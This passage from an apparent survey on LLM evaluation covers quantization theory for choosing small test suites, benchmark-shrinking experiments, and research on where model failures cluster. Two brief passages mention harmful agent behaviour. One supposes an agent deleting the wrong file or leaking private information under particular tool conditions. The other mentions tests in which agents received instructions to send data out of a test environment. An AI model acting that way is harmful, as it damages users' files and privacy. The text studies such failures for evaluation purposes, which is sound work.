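*Partial functional quantization and generalized bridges* (2011) derives a similar bound in the same way. No better bound is possible without further assumptions about the scores. Lemaire, Montes and Pagès (2019), in *New Weak Error bounds and expansions for Optimal Quantization*, note that among all functions with L = 1, the largest possible error is exactly the average distance. The distance to the nearest prototype is a function that reaches this maximum. It is zero at every prototype, so the suite's mean score would be zero even though the problem gets steadily worse away from the tested prompts.

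The bound is weak for small suites in many dimensions. With d = 10 and k = 100, the rough formula gives a root-mean-square distance of 0.63S. If the score can change from 0 to 1 over a distance S, the bound on the error is 0.63, which is useless for a proportion. To guarantee an error of at most one percentage point, the score must change by no more than about 1.6 points over a distance S. Enlarging the suite also tightens the bound, but halving the distance takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many prompts.

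Lemaire and colleagues describe a faster convergence rate for functions whose slope also changes gradually. In one dimension, the error then shrinks as 1/k² instead of 1/k, because errors on opposite sides of a prototype largely cancel. This cancellation requires each prototype to be the mean of its cell. Medoids only approximate those means, so an evaluation suite made of medoids gets only part of the benefit.

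The bound is uninformative for a rare yes-or-no failure because the score jumps between pass and fail. If one prompt passes and another 0.01S away fails, L must be at least 100/S. The bound on the error is then at least 63, but two proportions can never differ by more than 1. Even a bound of one percentage point would not help a tester find the failure, because a suite could report 0% when the true rate is 0.02% and still satisfy it.

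Evidence on whether real scores change smoothly with a question's meaning is mixed. *Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Models via Collaborative Filtering* (2025) paired each question in one MMLU task with its nearest neighbour in meaning. It found no obvious relationship between how close the two questions were and how similarly models performed on them.

*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) found a more regular pattern in how much individual reviews contributed to the quality of a summary. On a scale from 0 to 10, two reviews' contributions differed by at most 2.5 times the distance between their embeddings, with a few outliers. A graded measure of quality is more likely to change gradually than a yes-or-no failure.

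Using the source models' scores as coordinates guarantees that neighbouring prompts have similar outcomes on those models. But if a new model has a failure that none of the source models had, their scores give no information about which prompts trigger it.

When a failure rate is estimated from random prompts, the standard error does not depend on the dimension or on how abruptly outcomes change. For a true failure rate of 2% and 100 prompts, it is 1.4 percentage points. A suite may instead have to work for every function whose slope stays below a given limit. For that case, *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) proves that, for many distributions in two or more dimensions, the worst error shrinks asymptotically at about the same rate with random points as with chosen ones. Careful placement can still lower the error by a constant factor.

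### Limits from the pool, the algorithm and changes in traffic

A suite can include only prompts that were in the pool it was selected from. If a kind of prompt occurs once in 10,000 uses, a random pool of 2,000 prompts has an 82% chance of containing none, in which case no clustering method can select one. A larger pool helps only if it comes from a source that produces that kind of prompt. A million questions from public exams may include nothing like the prompts users send in the middle of a long conversation.

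A finite pool is a smaller problem for the average error. Liu and Pagès (2018), in *Convergence Rate of Optimal Quantization and Application to the Clustering Performance*, studied codebooks that are optimal for a random sample of n inputs and measured their error on the full distribution. For normal data, this error exceeds the smallest possible error by at most order log n/√n. Increasing the pool from 10,000 to one million reduces that bound by a factor of about 6.7. A codebook can be close to optimal on average even if its pool lacks whole kinds of prompt.

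Lloyd's algorithm may also leave out common prompts when it stops at a poor solution. *Structures of Spurious Local Minima in k-means* (Qian, Zhang and Chen, 2020) gives an example with three equally common groups on a line, centred at −2, 0 and 2. The algorithm can stop with two prototypes in the group at −2 and one at 1, between the other two groups. If each group extends 0.3 on either side of its centre, the average error is about 23 times the optimum. The medoid for the prototype at 1 can come from only one of the groups at 0 and 2, so a third of all prompts would have no representative.

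Qian and colleagues proved that for well-separated groups of equal size, in essentially all poor solutions some groups have several prototypes while others share one. A suite built from such a solution can therefore omit a common kind of prompt, and a new run from different starting points may omit a different kind.

A better starting method, k-means++, picks each new starting point with probability proportional to its squared distance from those already chosen. This favours distant groups, but later steps can undo the advantage. Weiss studied a fast version of k-means in FAISS, a library for searching large collections of vectors. The program regularly deletes any cluster with less than a tenth of the average number of inputs and uses its centre to split a large one.

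In Weiss's test, 20 large groups had 2,000 points each and three distant groups had 80 each. K-means++ put a starting centre in each small group. The usual size rule deleted all three centres in each of ten runs, but adding a check on their distance from other centres preserved them. The library now turns deletion off by default for two-dimensional data like this. In a suite of 100, the rule's cutoff of a tenth of the average cluster is 0.1% of prompts, so it would delete a prototype for the company's 300 failing prompts however far they were from the others. But on the image and web-search embeddings Weiss tested, the distance check never changed the result, because every small cluster was close to another one.

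Traffic can also change after the company chooses its suite. Kreitmeier and Linder (2012), in *Entropy Density and Mismatch in High-Rate Scalar Quantization With Rényi Entropy Constraint*, restate a theorem of Bucklew for this case. The error integral from the large-codebook theory still applies, but with the new data density and the old point density. The resulting error is always larger than that of a codebook designed for the new data, unless the old and new data distributions are the same.

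The earlier two-region example had 100 prototypes in the dense region and ten in the sparse one. If traffic changes so that half of all inputs fall in each region, the best codebook has 55 prototypes in each. On the new traffic, the old codebook's average squared error is about 15 times that of the best codebook.

Old cell weights can cause even larger errors. Suppose the model fails on every input in the formerly sparse region. The old weights give an estimated failure rate of about 0.1%, but the true rate is now 50%. Counting the new inputs in each cell and updating the weights would correct the estimate without any new medoids.

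Reweighting the existing prototypes is not enough when entirely new kinds of prompt appear. In *Mismatch in High-Rate Entropy-Constrained Vector Quantization*, Gray and Linder (2003) point out that the known mismatch theorems essentially require the ratio of the new density to the old to be bounded. That ratio is unbounded where new prompts fall in a region that had no old traffic. Adding more prototypes from the old traffic would not necessarily provide one closer to the new prompts.

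### Failures that the theory does not cover

Vector quantization concerns the choice of prompts, so it cannot predict which rare outputs a suite will miss. Even if every prompt in a cell is identical, so that the quantization error is zero, a single response to the medoid may not show the failure. (Measured rates of rare outputs come from experiments with repeated sampling.)

Other failures come from the system around the model. An AI agent might delete the wrong file only when a search tool times out, or reveal private information only when a particular document appears in its context. A test that runs the prompt alone will pass every time. A tester could add these conditions to the coordinates, and the theory would then apply to the combined inputs. But the log would have to record the conditions, and each independent one would raise the effective dimension.

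### Predictions

The theory and the calculations above lead to these predictions:

1. A small suite of medoids will reproduce average scores much better than it reveals rare failures, because a failure on 0.02% of prompts hardly changes the average.
2. Medoids will include small, tight groups above the size-and-distance threshold more reliably than random samples do. They will include distant groups below it less often.
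3. When the effective dimension is high, medoids and random samples will represent thinly scattered rare prompts about equally well.
4. If closeness between prompts does not predict whether the model fails, medoids will miss failures about as often as the same number of random prompts. They will do worse if failures lie near the edges of cells.
5. Suites chosen using the scores of source models will estimate averages well for similar models, but they will be less reliable for a model with new kinds of failure.
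6. Repeating the clustering from different starting points will change which groups the suite omits.
7. As traffic changes, a fixed suite will become less accurate. Updating the weights will help when the proportions of familiar prompts have changed, but not when new kinds of prompt appear.
8. Sampling more responses to the same medoids will reveal rare outputs, but it will not reveal failures that occur only on kinds of prompt the suite lacks.

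## Experiments that shrink benchmarks to a few prompts

Researchers can easily test whether a small suite reproduces average scores, because public leaderboards record how hundreds of models did on every question of large benchmarks. They can estimate a model's score from a few questions and compare the estimate with its known score on all of them. Most of these experiments cluster questions by source models' scores on them rather than by meaning. The source models have already been run on the whole benchmark, and their scores on a question serve as its coordinates.

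### Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks

In *Anchor Points* (2023), Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues collected the answers of 87 language models and model-prompt pairs on six classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. For many pairs of questions, a model's confidence in the correct answer to one predicted its confidence in the correct answer to the other, so asking both added little information.

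With ten source models, each question is represented by a list of ten confidences, one from each model. The distance between two questions is 1 − r, where r is the correlation between their lists after a transformation that stretches values near 0 and 1. A k-medoids algorithm then chooses up to 30 questions, called anchor points, that minimise the total distance from every question to its nearest anchor. This amounts to vector quantization with squared error, because 1 − r is half the squared distance between two lists once each is shifted to mean zero and scaled to length 1. A new model's score is its average confidence on the anchors, with each anchor weighted by the share of questions nearest to it.

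Vivek and colleagues used this score to rank the other 77 models. They measured agreement with the true ranking using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for an identical order and about 0 for an unrelated one. Over suites of one to 30 questions, the normalised average τ was 0.61 for anchor points and 0.53 for random questions. Medoids from a general-purpose sentence embedding reached 0.33, and an embedding model trained on the task reached 0.52. In a separate test on six academic subjects, high school physics and college physics shared more vocabulary than any other pair, but their questions were often not nearest neighbours in the space of model scores.

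In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong. They represented each question as a list of ones and zeros, one per source model. They then grouped the lists with k-means and used the medoids as the suite, with the usual cell weights.

A second version uses item response theory (IRT), a statistical model from educational testing. It gives the probability that model l answers question i correctly as

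1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ · θₗ + βᵢ))

where θₗ describes the model's abilities, αᵢ the abilities that the question requires, and βᵢ its difficulty. K-means then clusters the fitted values of α and β, which come to at most 16 numbers per question. The fitted model can also predict answers to questions outside the suite, and the final estimate blends these predictions with the weighted score.

| Benchmark | Questions in full | Questions in reduced suite | Models with results |
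|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | about 29,000 | 600 | 395 |
| MMLU | about 14,000 | 100 | 395 |
| HELM Lite | about 10,000 | 1,000 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | 100 | 100 |

For the two largest benchmarks, three quarters of the models were source models and the rest were test models. The best methods had an average error of about two percentage points on all four benchmarks. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, the error stayed within about four points for all but one of 99 test models.

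These results support the prediction that small suites reproduce average scores well. But two percentage points on MMLU are about 280 questions, far more than a rare failure would affect.

### Questions that every source model passes

With right-or-wrong scores, the squared distance between two questions is the number of source models that passed one and failed the other. Questions that every source model passed are therefore at distance zero, whatever they are about. A question about arithmetic and one about drug doses would be far apart on a map of prompt meaning, but here they can have the same coordinates, even if a new model passes the first and fails the second.

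Suppose every source model passes the same 4,000 of a benchmark's 10,000 questions, and a new model fails 40 of those 4,000. The 4,000 questions share a single point, so an optimal suite needs only one prototype for them. Any of them could be the medoid, so the prototype has a 1% chance of exposing a failure. A random sample of 100 questions would contain about 40 from this group and have a 33% chance of exposing at least one failure.

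The theory of large codebooks predicts the direction of this effect, since an optimal codebook has fewer prototypes per input in dense regions than a random sample has. In the space of source-model scores, the densest point may be the set of questions that every source model passes. A clustered suite can therefore include too few of these questions to catch a new failure among them, even though they look ordinary rather than rare.

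Ties are especially common when there are few source models. Ten models with right-or-wrong scores can produce at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different lists of scores, however many questions the benchmark has. In *Learning More from Less*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested suites built from ten source models on five benchmarks. Their version of Anchor Points, which clustered right-or-wrong scores instead of confidences, had an average error of 11.1 percentage points with 100 questions and 9.9 with 200. Random questions had average errors of 3.3 and 2.3 points, respectively. Anchor Points probably improved slowly partly because extra prototypes cannot separate questions that share a point.

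With 30 questions, increasing the number of source models from five to 20 reduced the error of Anchor Points from 21.0 points to 8.0. *Learning More from Less* proposes taking each question's coordinates from the source models' internal activations, so questions with the same scores can have different positions. With ten source models and the same prediction step, choosing 30 questions this way gave an error of 4.9 points, compared with 5.5 for clustering right-or-wrong scores.

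The original Anchor Points method also reduces ties by using confidences, because two models can both pass a question with different levels of confidence. But adding source models or measuring their behaviour more finely can't guarantee a separate position for questions that trigger a failure none of those models had.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested a milder version of this problem with 40 models specialised in fields such as code, biology and finance. Clustering by correctness became less accurate on these models, while the IRT version lost only a little accuracy. They expect larger errors for models that fail simple questions but answer complicated ones correctly, and recommend updating the suite with results from newer models. Such an update can help only after some source model has shown the new failure.

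### Random questions with a better estimate

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, questioned whether careful selection matters. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each, and allowed every method 50 questions per new model. In the first test, the source models were a random three quarters of all models. In the second, the source models were the weakest half and the new models were the top 30%, which is closer to what a developer faces when testing an improved model.

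The table gives the average error in percentage points for six of the methods.

| Method | Choice of questions | New models similar to source models | New models stronger than source models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Random | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | Clustering | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| IRT blend from tinyBenchmarks | Clustering | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Regression | Random | 2.9 | 13.6 |
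| Regression | Best of 10,000 random samples | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| AIPW | Random | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The regression learns from the source models how scores on the 50 questions relate to scores on the full benchmark. For similar models, it beat both clustering methods even though its questions were chosen at random. Searching through 10,000 random samples for a better one added little. Zhang and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit comes from the prediction step and relatively little from the choice of questions.

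When the new models were stronger, the regression lost its advantage and its error rose to almost three times that of a plain average, because the relationship fitted to weak models no longer held. In general, the error in estimating a new model's score was larger when its pattern of right and wrong answers was less like those of the source models. This correlation appeared for almost every method except the plain average of random questions, which doesn't use source models. This supports the prediction that suites chosen from source models' scores become less reliable when a new model behaves differently.

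AIPW, short for augmented inverse propensity weighting, was the exception among the methods that use source models. It predicts the new model's score on every question, then uses the predictions only to correct the random sample:

estimate = sample average + (1 − n/N) × (predicted average of the other questions − predicted average of the sample)

Here n is the number of questions in the sample and N the number in the benchmark. Suppose a model scores 70% on a small sample from a large benchmark, and the predictions average 72% on the sample and 68% on the rest. The sample appears four points easier than the rest, so the estimate falls to about 66%. If the predictions are useless, the correction averages roughly zero, and the method behaves much like a plain random sample. AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks in the test with stronger models, but it reduced the error by only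 12.6% on average.

In Zhang and colleagues' results, regression on 50 questions had an average error of 2.9 points, compared with 3.3 for a plain average of 100 random questions. These figures don't support their claim that a random sample twice as large outperforms every other method, even for similar models.

### Choosing questions that help the regression

In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) agree that regression matters but find that selecting the questions most useful to the regression can also help. They select questions with minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR), an established algorithm that relies on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

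1. Start with the question whose scores contain the most information about the source models' full benchmark scores.
2. For every remaining question, divide its information about the full scores by its average information about the questions already in the suite.
3. Add the question with the highest ratio, and repeat until the suite is large enough.

The prediction step uses kernel ridge regression on the scores for individual questions and pairs of questions. A model that passes two particular questions may be better than predicted from the two results separately.

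The main experiments covered 13 benchmarks with right-or-wrong scores. They used 15, 30 or 50 source models, chosen to cover the whole range of ability, and suites containing 5%, 10% or 15% of each benchmark. With 30 or 50 source models, mRMR with kernel ridge regression had the lowest errors and the most accurate rankings. With 15, it identified informative questions less reliably, and the IRT blend had lower errors. Applying kernel ridge regression to the questions chosen by Anchor Points also greatly improved the results, which is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' view that the prediction step is important.

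An appendix repeats the test with stronger models. The table gives results on seven benchmarks, using suites of 10% of each benchmark and 30 source models. Errors are in percentage points. In the last two columns, the source models come from the weakest half of models.

| Method | Error, similar models | Kendall's τ, similar models | Error, stronger models | Kendall's τ, stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
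| mRMR with kernel ridge regression | 1.5 | 0.84 | 10.5 | 0.51 |
| IRT blend | 1.9 | 0.80 | 3.7 | 0.73 |
| AIPW | 2.4 | 0.77 | 2.9 | 0.77 |
| Random questions, plain average | 2.8 | 0.77 | 3.1 | 0.76 |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 3.8 | 0.74 | 9.0 | 0.69 |

The method that worked best for new models similar to the source models had the largest error of the five for stronger ones. It put about 8% of model pairs in the wrong order when the models were similar and 24% when they were stronger. Bowyer and colleagues recommend it for routine work such as tracking a model during training, where the source models represent the new ones well.

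A method can be just as accurate on models from an unfamiliar developer. When Bowyer and colleagues held out whole families of models, such as Qwen or Llama, the error of mRMR stayed at 1.5 points, while the error of Anchor Points rose from 3.4 to 4.2. But new families can still have much the same strengths and weaknesses as old ones, so this test provides little evidence about failures that no source model had.

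Clustering roughly preserved the benchmark's mix of easy and hard questions, whereas mRMR favoured questions of medium difficulty. The definition of mutual information partly explains mRMR's preference. A question that all 30 source models pass provides no information about which of them is better. A question that 29 of them pass provides at most 0.21 bits, compared with at most 1 bit for a question that half of them pass.

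Because of the focus on medium difficulty, the regression overestimated the weakest models and underestimated the strongest. A model much better or worse than the source models may pass or fail every question in such a suite, so Bowyer and colleagues advise against using it for those models. A suite with hardly any easy questions is also unlikely to reveal that an otherwise strong model has started to fail on a few of them.

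Clustering at least keeps some easy questions. This experiment's source models included weak ones that failed on easy material, so probably fewer questions were tied at the same point than in the example of 4,000. A safety benchmark that nearly every source model passes would have many more ties.

The broader mix also helped when questions were chosen using one measure and then used to predict another. On four sets of Python programming problems, Bowyer and colleagues chose questions using the success rate of single attempts, then predicted how often models would solve a problem at least once in up to 64 attempts. With suites containing 10% and 15% of the questions, Anchor Points combined with regression gave the best predictions. More attempts make every problem easier, so a question of medium difficulty with one attempt may be easy with 64.

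However, clustering was less consistent. When the random seed and source models changed, mRMR was more likely than the competing methods to choose the same questions again. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Anchor Points produced two distinct groups of predictions from very different suites. This fits the prediction that repeating the clustering changes what a suite omits, although some of the variation arose because the source models also changed.

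### The reply from BayesAME

Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues (2026), in *BayesAME*, reply to Zhang and colleagues and argue that choosing questions does beat selecting them at random. Their method chooses questions separately for each new model, so different models can be tested on different questions.

BayesAME first groups questions with identical source-model scores into buckets. It estimates the new model's ability on each bucket, starting from the source models' average and assuming that the new model has similar abilities on buckets with similar scores. After each answer, it updates these estimates and picks the question that should most reduce the uncertainty about the full score. It stops when the estimate of the full score has settled and its 95% interval is narrow enough.

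The experiments covered seven benchmarks. In the harder of two tests, the ten best models served as the new models, and the source models came from the rest after the next 20% were left out to create a gap between the two groups. In both tests, BayesAME estimated full scores more accurately than averaging scores on randomly chosen questions, and it outperformed a sequential version of Anchor Points. Cordero Encinar and colleagues also ran BayesAME with random questions, which separates the effect of question selection from that of the statistical model. Selection gave a clear advantage when nearly every question had a different list of source-model scores. Larger pools of source models and continuous scores, such as the probability a model assigned to the correct answer, made this more likely.

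BayesAME switches to random selection when too many questions have the same list of source-model scores. Cordero Encinar and colleagues explain that a new model may behave differently on questions that these scores group together. With half of the available source models, the method switched to random selection on three of the six benchmarks with right-or-wrong scores, and on a fourth when the new models were stronger.

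So the two sides disagree less than they first appear to. BayesAME shows that a detailed record of source-model behaviour can make selection worthwhile, even for stronger models. It doesn't show that a fixed suite of medoids beats random questions, and comparisons by Zhang and colleagues and by Bowyer and colleagues suggest that a simple weighted average of medoids usually doesn't. Both sides also judge selection by how well it estimates the full score.

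### Accurate averages and missed failures

All of these experiments measure errors in average scores, errors in rankings, or both. The more recent *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) also compares methods by the mean absolute error of their predicted scores. None of these papers measures the recall of rare failures, meaning the share of a model's types of rare failure that a reduced suite exposes.

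Researchers could run a partial test with the leaderboard data by finding the questions that a new model fails but nearly every source model passes, grouping them into kinds of failure, and counting how many kinds appear in the suite. Counting individual questions would be less useful, because a suite of 100 MMLU questions contains fewer than 1% of the benchmark however they are chosen. The test would cover only failures on questions already in the benchmark. Cell weights in these experiments also reflect how many questions of each kind the benchmark contains rather than how often users ask them.

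Methods in some of the papers predict answers to individual questions, which comes closer to finding failures. Vivek and colleagues ran the model Falcon-7B on 30 of 872 sentences from film reviews. Their method predicted its answers to the other 842 with 92% agreement and identified broad regions where the model was weak. But a method can reach high agreement without finding any rare failures. If a model fails on one question in 1,000, predicting that it always succeeds gives 99.9% agreement.

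An estimated average can also be accurate when many individual predictions are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel. *Learning More from Less* compared two methods that each used 20 questions on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Their errors in the average score were almost the same, but their agreement on individual questions differed by about nine percentage points.

The ethics statement of *Anchor Points* provides the most direct evidence on rare inputs. Vivek and colleagues compared maps of Falcon-7B's predicted and actual answers on the film-review sentences. They found that the anchors poorly represented a small group of sentences in sparser regions, and that this persisted across random seeds and suite sizes. They describe it as a systematic failure to generalise to a minority of the data.

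This looks like the common claim about vector quantization, but the theory does not fully explain it. Two underlying dimensions were enough to approximate all 87 models' confidences on these sentences, and in so few dimensions an optimal codebook covers sparse regions much better than a random sample does. The group may have been too small or too close to other sentences to get its own anchor, or the source models' confidences may have predicted Falcon-7B's answers there poorly. Vivek and colleagues do not report the size of the group or whether random questions would have represented it better. "Sparse" here also refers to an unusual pattern of model confidences, so sentences of this kind need not be rare in use.

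## Studies of whether failures fall on rare prompts

An optimal codebook leaves rare prompts further from their prototypes than common ones. This distance helps predict which failures a suite will miss, but only if models fail more often on prompts that are far from a prototype. Research on the causes of errors gives some reason to expect that they do, but researchers who collect and sort failures find many that rarity doesn't explain.

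### Three kinds of density

A prompt can be rare in the training data that the model learned from, in the traffic that users send, or in the evaluation pool from which a tester picks a suite. Suppose an online shop runs a chatbot and tests it on a suite picked from public exam questions. The three densities might then look like this:

| Kind of prompt | Training data | The shop's traffic | Evaluation pool |
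|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a famous scientist | Dense | Sparse | Dense |
| Questions about last week's change to the returns policy | Absent | Dense | Absent |
| Requests for a program in an obscure language | Sparse | Sparse | Absent |

Clustering prompts by meaning reflects only how densely the pool covers each kind of prompt. If the pool is a random sample of traffic, its density matches that of traffic, but the training data may still differ from both. Even if models fail where their training data are sparse, a codebook will have large quantization errors on those failures only if the same prompts are also sparse in the pool. Most evidence linking rarity to failure concerns only rarity in the training data.

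### Facts seen once in training

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on the error rate of a base model, which has learned to imitate a large body of text but has had no further training as an assistant. The bound applies to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that a model cannot work out from patterns in other data.

The singleton rate is the number of questions that appear exactly once in the training data with an answer, divided by the total number of training examples. Suppose the data contain ten statements of birthdays: six for one famous person, two for another, and one each for two obscure people. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%. An estimator that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of observations seen only once to approximate the chance that the next observation will be new. About 20% of future questions should therefore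 concern people whose birthdays are not in the training data.

With a probability of at least 99%, the theorem gives

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and m is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays). The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model gives responses that it rates above a certain probability and how often those responses occur in the training distribution. For a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0, the bound is 18.0% with 100 million examples but 7.7% with one million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can achieve an error rate close to s, so the bound is nearly the best possible when N and m are large.

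The theorem assumes that every question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of the others, and that the answer can be written in only one way. It also assumes that the training data contain no errors and that future questions come from the same distribution. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors when the data contain mistakes or when a fact can take several forms. A model can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" whenever it lacks the fact, but it would then be miscalibrated in the sense of δ. Training after the base stage could teach a model to answer this way, although Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage it by giving no credit for such answers.

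The singleton rate depends on how often the same question repeats, whereas vector quantization depends on how many similar questions lie nearby. Questions about the birthdays of 10,000 obscure people differ only in the name, so an embedding model may place them all in one dense region even though each fact is rare. If the model fails on 20% of these questions, five medoids from the region have about a 67% chance of including at least one failure, assuming that they fail independently at that rate.

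Kalai and colleagues also describe errors with causes other than rarity. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3, rather than 1, in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, counts letters reliably, so they think the error is due more to V3's limitations than to the question being unfamiliar. Base models also copy mistakes from their training data, including common misconceptions, which a model may repeat because it has seen them many times.

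### Programming languages with little training text

In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) compared models' performance on familiar and unfamiliar programming languages. They wrote 80 short problems at four levels of difficulty and asked five models to solve them in five esoteric languages, which programmers invent as curiosities. In Whitespace, for example, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. No model solved more than 11.2% in any esoteric language, even with the language's documentation in the prompt and up to five rounds of feedback, and all the problems solved in these languages were at the easiest level. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised the average score by only 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

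The same problems were much easier for models working as agents. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, let six models edit files, run code without limit and submit up to three solutions per problem. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. The table compares the best results from the earlier study with those of one agent, GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting. GPT-5.4 was also one of the five models in the earlier study.

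| Language | GitHub repositories | Best score in EsoLang-Bench | GPT-5.4 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% | Not tested |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% | Not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% |

The gap between Python and the esoteric languages is consistent with models failing where training data are sparse. Among the five esoteric languages, though, the number of repositories is barely correlated with the score (rank correlation 0.1). Whitespace, for example, has more repositories than Befunge-98 but a much lower score.

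The languages are also hard by design. Sharma and Chopra reply that AI systems have solved far harder mathematical problems, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain such low scores. But writing a long Brainfuck program by hand requires careful bookkeeping, which is hard in a different way from finding a proof. The strongest agents often avoided this bookkeeping by writing Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code. With Python generators, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 64 of the 80 Brainfuck problems and GPT-5.4 solved 79. When Sharma and colleagues banned generators but left the other tools in place, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 27 and GPT-5.4 solved 29.

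Weaker agents improved when given working helper code. On Brainfuck, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 12 problems solved to 64, and GPT-5.4 mini from 5 to 53. Written advice describing the same strategy barely helped either model. The amount of Brainfuck in each model's training data was the same throughout, so predicting failure from training density also requires knowing what tools the model has.

The six agents still differed far more on unfamiliar languages than on ordinary tests. Their average scores ranged from 11.3% to 99.7% on the esoteric languages, but only from 73.0% to 79.6% on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to popular Python projects. A suite without unfamiliar languages would therefore make the weakest of these agents look nearly as good as the strongest. Clustering prompts by meaning might omit these languages, because "sort these numbers in Python" and "sort these numbers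 in Brainfuck" differ by one word and could share a cell.

### Grouping tasks by which models fail them

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) looked for groups of failures among 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks, using results from 18 models. If failures were isolated accidents on unusual prompts, they would form few groups. Saban kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four frontier models had failed. He represented each task by combining an embedding of its text, weighted 0.1, with a list of which models passed it, weighted 0.9. He reduced this representation to 30 dimensions and clustered the tasks with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups and leaves isolated points unassigned.

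| Basis for clustering | Clusters | Tasks left unassigned | Clusters spanning several benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 15 | 45.2% | 40.0% |
| Mostly results, some text | 25 | 3.0% | 86.7% |
| Results only | 16 | 20.3% | 81.2% |

Some clusters joined tasks on very different subjects, such as school science and arithmetic. But the 25 clusters overlap considerably, with a silhouette score of only 0.12. A score of 1 means clusters are well separated, and a score of about 0 means they overlap.

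Saban checked this structure by shuffling each model's results among the tasks 1,000 times. This preserved every model's pass rate but removed any tendency for models to fail the same tasks. The silhouette score was always lower after shuffling, but he kept the original cluster labels instead of reclustering the shuffled data. Those labels came from the real results, so shuffled results would fit them worse even if the original clusters were only noise.

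A test on held-out models gives better evidence. Saban left out each model in turn, rebuilt the clusters from the other 17, and ranked the held-out model's weaknesses using a small sample of tasks. With 50 tasks spread across the clusters, the Kendall's τ between this ranking and the true ranking was 0.81, compared with 0.64 for tasks spread across the benchmarks and 0.34 for random tasks. With 100 tasks, spreading them across clusters no longer did better than spreading them across benchmarks (0.74 against 0.76).

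Some of the clusters may come from faulty grading. All four frontier models failed the same 453 of 500 elementary Python problems from the MBPP benchmark, but only four of 164 from HumanEval, a similar benchmark. They also all failed the same 356 of 500 MMLU questions, so MBPP and MMLU account for 809 of the 836 tasks that all four models failed. In a cluster about business governance, GPT-5.4 failed 96% of the tasks, while Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model, failed 52%. A scoring program that rejects correct answers written in a certain format would produce results like these, and the rejected answers would form a very coherent cluster.

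Saban found clearly faulty grading in another part of the study, where agents received instructions to send data out of a test environment. For one type of attack, an AI judge marked 73% to 100% of runs as successful, depending on the model, although no agent had made a network connection.

He also applied the method to 363 conversations with five models, this time using only the results. The largest of six clusters held 162 tasks, mostly from the longest conversations, and every model failed them. These tasks involved skills as different as resolving ambiguity and keeping to a format. Conversation length seems to matter more here than subject, so a codebook built on subject matter could scatter these failures over many cells.

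### Grouping failures by the kind of error

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, argue that embeddings of prompts alone tend to group failures by topic and so mix errors with different causes. Their system, ProbeLLM, adds a description of the error. It works in four steps:

1. A language model writes new test questions with checkable answers, either on unexplored topics or as variants of earlier questions.
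2. For each failure, another model describes how the answer differs from the correct one.
3. An embedding model converts the question and this description together into one list of numbers.
4. HDBSCAN groups the failures, and a language model summarises each group after comparing failures at its edge with the nearest questions that the target model answered correctly.

The main experiments covered 12 models, with 100 tests for each of five benchmarks. ProbeLLM found 10 groups of failures for DeepSeek-V3.2, averaging about 11 failures each, and 19 groups for Llama 3.1 8B, averaging about 13. For each of these two models, failures from the existing benchmarks formed only four groups, which were larger.

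Huang and colleagues had people evaluate the groups, which scored 0.93 for accuracy. They interpret this as evidence that the groups are coherent and well separated. They also tried a range of clustering settings. Pairs of failures that shared a group under at least one setting did so under 55% to 82% of settings on average, depending on the model. However, HDBSCAN left between 32% and 51% of failures ungrouped for the five models with published figures.

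The search may create some of the groups. About half of ProbeLLM's tests are often variants of earlier questions, and it more often selects questions whose variants tend to fail. A single weakness can therefore produce a tight group of failures even if users would rarely encounter it. The number of groups measures how varied the discovered failures are, not how densely failures occur in ordinary traffic.

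One result suggests that the failures of better models lie in more specialised areas. The average error rate in ProbeLLM's tests fell from 75% for GPT-3.5 to 29% for GPT-5.2, and the number of groups of failures fell from 16 to five. One remaining group concerned hyperfine splitting, a topic in spectroscopy. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a shift of failures towards niche subjects. The smaller number of groups is weaker evidence, because models with fewer failures generally had fewer groups.

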